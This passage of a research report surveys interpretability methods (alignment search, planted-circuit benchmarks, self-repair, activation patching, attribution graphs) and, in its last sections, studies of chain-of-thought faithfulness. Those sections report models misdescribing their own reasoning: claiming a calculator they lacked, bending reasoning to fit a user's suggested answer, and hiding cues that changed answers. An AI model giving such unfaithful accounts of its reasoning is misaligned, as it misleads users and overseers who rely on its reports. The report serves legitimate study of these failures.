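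All these explanations remain possible even though the researchers can see and change every unit. An observer who sees only outputs cannot rule out any of the explanations, since they all give the right outputs. That observer must also consider every other network with the same behaviour.

### Alignment maps without limits

So far, particular units have represented each variable. Distributed alignment search looks for variables spread over many units. It applies a reversible map φ to a layer's activations, copies some of the new coordinates from one run to another, and then undoes the map. The map is usually a rotation, but the method's underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require this. In that theory, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect.

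*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Every layer must be able to produce every output from some setting of its activations, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

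A small change to the five-variable network shows how such a map can work. If both hidden units take X₁ + 1.1X₂ as input instead of X₁ + X₂, the outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become 0, 0.9, 1 and −0.1. The network still computes XOR after rounding, and each input now produces a different hidden state. An algorithm could also compute XOR by copying X₁ into a variable V and outputting V XOR X₂, but nothing in the network's rules suggests that the network works this way.

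Let φ map each input's hidden state to the pair (X₁, X₂). Copying the first coordinate from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Inverting φ then gives the hidden state for the input (1, 1), and the network outputs −0.1. This counts as 0, as the algorithm predicts. The other 15 tests succeed in the same way. All 16 would succeed in any network that computes XOR and gives the four inputs different hidden states, because φ identifies the input and looks up the hidden state of a different input with the required answer. If an algorithm needs a combination that no input produces, φ can use any spare hidden state with the right output.

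A rotation can't do this here. The output is a weighted sum of H₁ and H₂, so copying one rotated coordinate adds g(source) − g(base) to the output, where g is a number that depends on the input. Three of the tests then make incompatible demands:

- Copying V from (1, 0) into (0, 0) must change the answer to 1, so g(1, 0) − g(0, 0) must be above 0.5.
- Copying V from (0, 1) into (0, 0) must leave the answer at 0, so g(0, 1) − g(0, 0) can be at most 0.5.
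- Copying V from (1, 0) into (0, 1) must bring the output down from 0.9 to 0.5 or less, so g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) can be at most −0.4.

Adding the last two inequalities gives g(1, 0) − g(0, 0) ≤ 0.1, which contradicts the first. The test can reject an algorithm when only rotations are allowed, so passing it is evidence for the algorithm. Passing is no longer evidence if the maps are unlimited, because every network that meets the theorem's assumptions then passes.

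The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried rotations and flexible non-linear maps on real networks. One was a small network that decides whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. With rotations, accuracy for two of the three algorithms fell in the third layer. This drop, also seen in earlier work, seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy for both was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. Accuracy for the third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear maps were still too small.

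They also tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the key to" with the right name. Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights, and less accurately with fully trained models too small to learn the task. In both cases, the map must have supplied the ability that the model lacked.

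The problem showed up as low accuracy when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, but not when new sentences used familiar names. During the training of the largest model, accuracy with a rotation followed the model's own performance much more closely than accuracy with non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring rotations. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, in which case a rotation would miss them.

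### Networks with a planted algorithm

Another way to judge these methods is to build networks whose algorithm is known. The tool Tracr translates programs written in RASP, a simple language, into transformer weights. These networks look unnatural because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow such programs. They started from interchange intervention training, which penalises a network whenever copying an activation has a different effect from copying the matching variable in the program. With this method alone, parts of the network outside the planted circuit could still affect the output. Their stricter version also copies activations in those parts and penalises any change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 of these transformers, and the 16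 in the main evaluation passed every copying test on validation data, both inside and outside the circuit.

Copying activations in parts outside the planted circuits had little effect, but setting those parts to zero did change outputs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may be inexact, although they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can give a unit a value it never normally has.

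The benchmark scores a discovery method by how well it ranks a network's connections. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random connection from the planted circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of such interventions from gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes).

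Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight more planted programs and tested two newer methods on 16 cases. The first learns from the known circuits of other networks and had a median score of 0.946. The second trains a separate model for each network to select connections that preserve the output, and had a median of 0.950. A method can score this high even when the connections it ranks first are all wrong. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, and all 50 rank just below the top 5% of the others. The score is then about 0.95, although the first 47 or so connections on the list are outside the circuit.

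A high score also shows only that a method found the planted circuit. If the network contained another circuit that explained its behaviour equally well, a method that found that one would score lower. The stricter training makes a second circuit less likely by keeping parts outside the planted circuit from affecting the output. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

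*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a test that accepts more than one right answer. The researchers fine-tune a real model so that examples of a chosen behaviour update only a designated set of small added components, while all other data update every component. They then know which set contains the behaviour, but not which components in it are needed. A discovery method succeeds if it finds a circuit within the set that passes their checks.

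When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually rank candidate circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely the model's outputs match the intact model's when the values of everything outside the circuit are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this ranking on ten InterpBench networks. For each planted circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of its connections for others. They checked how often each circuit gave the same answers as the intact model on new inputs.

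When the replacement values came from other inputs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model less often than its rival in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 8.4% to 70.2% of comparisons. In one task, using zeros ranked the circuits in the wrong order in 72% of comparisons with the planted circuit, and the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

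The figures for zeros need some caution because Geng and colleagues always measured agreement using replacement values from other inputs, so part of the gap comes from comparing two kinds of replacement. The lower figures are a fairer test of the ranking. Even there, some reversals are to be expected, because faithfulness compares whole probability distributions while agreement compares only the top answers.

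Language models have no planted circuit, but researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that three methods had perfect patching scores on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small but recovered only 60% to 67% of the attention heads in the known circuit.

### Whether explanations must be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their results, including choosing the simplest explanation. They doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

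A more promising reply is to make the tests stricter. Full causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the second XOR network, either of two units could act as OR by itself, so copying the activation of either one can change the output. An explanation that mentions only one of them leaves out a unit that matters. The mappings with a gate in the second hidden layer have the same fault, because either of two units there can act as that gate. Requiring the omitted units to have no effect would reject all 12 mappings. An explanation that assigns OR to both units together might pass, or there might be no explanation as simple as a few logic gates. Adopting stricter tests means accepting that the current ones are too weak and that a simple explanation is no longer guaranteed. Alignment maps would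 also have to be limited, since the result of Sutter and colleagues applies to causal abstraction itself.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues had warned that replacing part of an activation can switch on pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanation still let people predict and change the network's behaviour.

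On this view, an explanation does not have to describe how the network really works. That matters little when two explanations make the same predictions in every experiment, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics do. But most of the explanations in this dispute make different predictions in some experiments. "OR and not AND" and its rival make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but different ones for the effect of copying AND from (1, 1) into (0, 0). Someone who relies on the rival to control the network will get that case wrong. The pragmatic view is therefore safest for the kinds of intervention that people have already tested.

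It remains unclear whether results from such small networks carry over to large ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that networks trained on logic gates differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks with more tasks had fewer. Language models have far more units and far more tasks, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger. Gupta and colleagues conclude only that a method that cannot find the circuit in InterpBench, a set of small networks, will not give faithful results on the largest language models.

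## Interventions on language models when part of the computation is left out

Researchers can list every circuit in a network with six hidden units, but not in a language model, so they typically intervene on a few components and let the rest run. Overwriting an activation removes confounding, but the change still passes through all the later components. The measured effect therefore includes the responses of all these components, including ones the researchers never examined.

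### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that the response of later layers can be large when researchers ablate (disable) an earlier one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while every other component keeps its original value. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and later layers are free to respond. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements.

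In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the same logit than in the intact model. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3.

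McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The later layers follow the same rules as before but receive different inputs. In a toy model from the paper, an input u sets x = u, and the output is

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

If u is 3, then x is 3 and y is 3. Setting x to 0 makes f equal to 3, so y stays at 3 and the ablation shows no effect, although x supplies the whole output in ordinary runs. Holding f at 0 as well makes y fall from 3 to 0, but an investigator can only do this after learning that f exists.

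Other researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, might be the reason. McGrath and colleagues found that Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, still compensated for ablated layers, so dropout isn't necessary for this effect. They did not establish the cause, and because they ablated whole layers, they could not tell which attention heads compensated for which.

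### What activation patching measures

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to single heads and shows that activation patching measures different quantities depending on the direction of copying. Let M be the component under study and B everything that bypasses it, including residual connections.

Four runs are needed. In Y₁₁, both M and B have their values from the clean prompt, and in Y₀₀ both have their values from the corrupted prompt. Y₀₁ is the clean run with M's corrupted value copied in, and Y₁₀ is the corrupted run with M's clean value copied in. The natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction (INT) are

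NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

PIE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

so that NIE = PIE + INT. Most studies copy corrupted values into a clean run, which gives the NIE. The recovery score described at the start of the report uses the opposite direction and is based on the PIE. The two agree only if there is no interaction, as these three rules show when M and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

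| Rule for Y | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With AND, M has an NIE of 1, and by symmetry so does B. The two scores add up to 2, although the output differs by only 1 between the clean and corrupted runs. With OR, both components have an NIE of 0, so ranking by NIE misses them both. Ranking by PIE finds both components of the OR but misses both components of the AND.

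For a smooth network, the interaction equals

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in M and B between the two prompts, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. If AND is written as M × B, the relevant second derivative is 1 and both changes are 1, so the interaction is 1. It is zero if the effects of M and B simply add up, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are very similar.

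Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differed in one word. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three different names fell to 0.15. The heads that seem important therefore depend heavily on the corrupted prompt and the direction of copying.

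Benchmarks with planted algorithms may not reveal this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 Tracr transformers.

### Interactions between heads in GPT-2

Indirect object identification is a good test case because earlier researchers had ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 Small as well as single heads. They described a circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect which name in the sentence occurs twice, S-inhibition heads use this information, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output. Negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

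Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) had the largest PIE of any head, 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its NIE was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

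Ranking by PIE has the opposite fault, because it can miss heads that work together. The nine heads that help to detect the repeated name are all among the top 26 by NIE, but only one is among the top 26 by PIE, because copying one such head's clean output into the corrupted run has little effect while the heads it works with are still corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the interaction, as a sign that a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, rather than trying to remove it.

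Finding out which other components are responsible for a single head's interaction requires ablating components together. The table shows how some effects changed. A positive number means that the component normally helps the model choose the right name.

| Component | Effect in the intact model | Other heads ablated | Effect after their ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head L10H2 | 0.05 | Name movers | 0.31 |
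| Backup head L11H2 | −0.36 | Name movers | 0.24 |
| Negative name mover L10H7 | −1.25 | S-inhibition head L8H6 | −0.62 |
| Negative name mover L10H7 | −1.25 | Name movers | 0.27 |
| All 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 | All 26 heads in the circuit | −1.08 |

L10H2 matters more once the name movers are removed, as a backup head should. But three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, although their individual interactions were negative, so the name movers are not what reduces their effect in the intact model. The heads outside the circuit change from helping to harming when the circuit is ablated, so ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

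Joint ablations can measure such dependencies, but there are too many possible ablations to try them all. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and about 10⁴³ possible groups. Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 because they already had a hypothesis about which heads to ablate together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that GPT-2's heads fall into unusually clear functional groups on this task, which made the interactions easier to interpret than they might be elsewhere.

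### Different inputs, different circuits

If components can substitute for one another, a search may find different circuits depending on the inputs it uses. Two 2026 studies of this question reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The model saw a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the first sequence again, and had to produce the next word in that sequence. The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes connections whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran three searches in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

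Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency affected which connections the search selected.

The connections that differed between conditions seemed to serve the same function. In the largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five. This raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in that condition and by 73.3 points in the others. Adding an equal number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three conditions performed practically as well as the full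 circuits.

Repeating the search in the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the test data from the other searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one circuit from an equivalence class, as Méloux and colleagues had found in much smaller networks. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

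They also swapped internal states between frequency bands, and in models above 70 million parameters the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the swap replaced the entire residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) at the position where the model makes its prediction. Once that total contains the answer, copying the total transfers the answer, however the model computed it.

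In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 slightly different versions of four tasks, varying their complexity, syntax or subject matter, and tested them on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each version, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and measured its faithfulness on the other versions. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

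In 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

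Rai and colleagues showed that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found on the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A third circuit, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of the third circuit's connections, 28% were in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a data set is therefore no evidence that the model processes all the examples in the same way.

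Neither study supports using overlap to decide whether two circuits represent the same mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues found overlaps below 0.4 between circuits that seemed to do the same thing. The two studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

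The disagreement is mainly about circuits that transfer poorly or in only one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. Rai and colleagues say that one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. Their circuits were all the same size relative to the model, so a difference in size cannot explain their results, but some versions of a task may need more connections than others.

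Their best evidence for separate mechanisms, the seven pairs that failed in both directions, is not conclusive. They allowed for chance variation in the test examples, but not for the variation between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues found. A model could also handle both versions with one large, redundant circuit, and each search could have kept a different part of it.

Changing the frequency of the words does not change the copying procedure, but adding another person to a sentence or asking about a later object may require a different procedure. The results are therefore compatible. Some differences between circuits come from the search and others from the model, and testing each circuit on the other inputs helps to distinguish them.

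The results of such tests also depend on what researchers count as part of a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem complete because the test kept rejected connections.

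### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph describes how a model processed one prompt. Its nodes are features or neurons, and the number on each edge estimates how much one node contributed to another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a version based on a replacement model, in which learned features replace the feedforward layers.

Researchers get a single number for each edge by treating the model as linear around the prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for Llama 3.1. The method freezes the attention patterns (the weights with which each head adds up information from other words), the divisors that normalise the activations, and one factor in each neuron's activation function, so that they keep their values from the original run. The contributions to a node then add up, and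 the researcher can trace them backwards from the output.

Learned features do not reproduce a layer's output exactly. An error node stands for the remainder, so that the graph accounts for the full activation. Suppose an earlier feature u is 1 and a layer's output is m = 4u + e, where the features explain the 4u and e is the error. If e is 1 on this prompt and the model's output is Y = 2m, then Y is 10. The graph attributes 8 of this to u and 2 to the error. Three different rules for e all fit:

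| Rule for the error | Y when u = 1 | Y after setting u to 0 | Fall in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| e = u | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| e = 2 − u | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A graph that treats the error as a constant predicts a fall of 8, which is right only for the first rule.

An error node's value is known, because it is the layer's real output minus the reconstruction, but the variables it contains and how they depend on earlier features are hidden. We can calculate the edges out of the node, as with the contribution of 2 to Y, but the edges into it are missing. The total effect of every earlier feature that could influence the error is therefore uncertain. If the node feeds two later features, it is also a common cause of both, and the graph does not show what they have in common.

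Intervening on the original model can supply some of this missing information. Setting u to 0 and measuring Y distinguishes the three rules in the example, and repeating this for other features shows how much each affects the output through all routes combined. These interventions do not show how many variables the error contains.

Freezing attention patterns hides a different set of edges, those from earlier features to the attention weights. Suppose a head multiplies a value of 5 by an attention weight of 0.8 and outputs 4. If removing an earlier feature lowers the value to 3, a graph with the weight frozen at 0.8 predicts an output of 2.4. But if removing the feature also lowers the weight to 0.4, the real output is 1.2.

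In the sequence-copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, one group of heads records which word came before each word, and heads in later layers use this record to find the word to copy. The record affects the output largely by changing where those later heads attend. If the attention patterns were frozen, the graph would show which word the later heads copied, but not why they attended to it.

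Arora and colleagues avoid the reconstruction error by using the model's own feedforward neurons as nodes. They freeze the nonlinear steps only when calculating contributions, and test the resulting circuits on the original model. Their main test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. They set all neurons outside the circuit to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form. They also ablated the circuit itself to see whether the preference disappeared. Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

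They also repeated an Anthropic case study in which a model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. They found small groups of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing these neurons' activity changed the answer.

These results are good evidence that the selected neurons matter, because the interventions took place in the original model. But the agreement test ablates only neurons, so it shows which neurons are enough when the attention heads still work. Circuits made of learned features have a further advantage in such comparisons, because Arora and colleagues allowed them to include error terms, each of which counts as one node however much of the computation it contains.

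### How papers describe their evidence

Researchers often describe the results of such experiments with words like "encodes" and "mediates". In the survey mentioned earlier, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording suggested. They recorded a possible gap when the wording was at the higher level.

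Some papers have shown that a model's activations predict a concept, but their wording suggested that the model uses the concept. Others changed the output by activation patching and described the patched part as "the circuit". Patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component could have the same effect. Self-repair and backup heads are reasons to doubt both claims.

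The survey was a pilot study. Few of the papers stated exactly which causal quantity they were estimating, so Joshi and colleagues assigned common verbs to levels themselves, and the result depends on those assignments. They acknowledge that some authors may use "encodes" by convention to mean only "predicts", and they attribute the gaps to the field's undeveloped terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The main annotator was less confident about the largest gaps, giving them an average confidence rating of 4.0, compared with 4.9 for claims without a gap. Agreement between the annotators' confidence ratings was close to chance.

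The count is also a poor measure of how many of the claims are true, because a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be correct. A paper could accurately report that ablating L9H9 lowers GPT-2's score by 0.294, and this would not count as a gap. But a reader who took that number as the head's contribution would be misled, because copying the same head's output into the corrupted run raises the score by 2.575.

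## Inferring what drives a language model from what it says and does

A language model can describe its own reasoning, so an observer who sees only outputs can ask how it reached an answer. Checking the description requires access to the model's internals. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had that access when they studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method schools teach.

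The researchers then traced the answer with an attribution graph, which contained two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

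Both methods rely on a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the tens digit depends on the carried 1 in the school method and on the rough estimate in the graph.

An intervention supports part of this account. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

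This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. It doesn't rule out carrying, because the school method also needs the last digit of 6 + 9, and the experiment left the rough estimate alone. The case against the model's description therefore depends mostly on the graph, which omits some of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

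Both methods return 95, so correct answers could never have exposed the discrepancy, but mistakes might. Forgetting to carry makes the answer 10 too low, and only in sums that need a carry. Combining a poor estimate with the right last digit also makes the answer wrong by 10, but the error can go either way and can occur in sums without a carry. An observer with a long record of mistakes could look for this difference, provided they had thought of both methods.

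Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its answer to "how did you get that?" is evidence of how people describe addition.

### Explanations that match the computation

Some of the model's explanations were more accurate. In one test, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of another diagnosis the model had represented, so the diagnosis given in the explanation had affected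 the original answer.

The model gave that explanation after its answer, but models can also write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed features for 4 and for division by 5 leading to 0.8, which the model then presented as the cosine. Suppressing those features made 0.8 less likely.

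An outside observer could have discovered much of this by changing the user's suggestion. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, the reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested, while in the square-root problem the model kept to the correct answer. An observer can also see that the suggestion altered an intermediate step, because the supposed cosine appears in the text before the final answer. The graph adds evidence of how the model got 0.8, but it doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

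### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers have repeated this kind of experiment with many questions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the cue changes the model's answer to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue. The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

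Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a test of this kind on three reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Another experiment suggested that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, makes these descriptions less faithful.

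The rate also depends heavily on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. We can therefore infer little from a single rate about how a model will describe a different kind of influence.

Random sampling can also distort the score. Suppose a cue changes 50 answers, and another 50 switch to the cued option by chance. A model that reported every real influence, and no others, would score only 50%. Asking each question many times, with and without the cue, reduces this problem.

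Even a truthful mention of the cue doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. The reasoning is a possible mediator between the question and the answer, and researchers can test its role by changing it. People can read and edit it without access to the network's interior, which they can't do with an activation. According to *Lie to Me*, earlier work on Claude models cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model can probably reach it in another way.

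Researchers do not always need to plant a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in ordinary use. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the real cause may be a general tendency to answer yes. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful on ordinary benchmark questions, but not entirely faithful.

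### What changing the prompt establishes

Editing a prompt is an intervention on the input, so if the model's behaviour changes more than it would by chance, the edit caused the change. This does not show which part of the edit mattered or how its effect passed through the network.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments. Their system, CHIVE, collects responses to tens of thousands of prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates each case with 5 to 15 edits. One case concerned a function in a computer program:

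randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. After the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it did so in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest limits, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

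The parameter names clearly affect the error, but at least two mechanisms inside Gemma could explain this. A common version of this function multiplies by max − min instead of max and does return 2 to 9, so the names may lead Gemma to recall that version. Or Gemma may treat any numbers with such names as the ends of a range, without recalling a particular function. The results with "upper" and "lower" are evidence against Gemma recalling one exact text, but it could still be recalling similar functions. Further edits to the prompt might distinguish these two explanations, but they could not distinguish two networks that respond identically to every prompt. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues treat their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

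They then tested whether reading a model's activations helps to predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim that an edit would change the target model's behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 points or less. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder and two models trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them.

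None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either of two target models. Predictors from two other companies gave the same result. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the concept that the edit targeted, but rarely connected them. The tool that describes activations stated the causal link explicitly for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour.

The result shows that reading activations does not guarantee that we know what drives a behaviour, but internal access could still help with such questions. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and every other intervention, because intervening comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The causal link might also be visible in the weights, or a better tool might find it in the activations.

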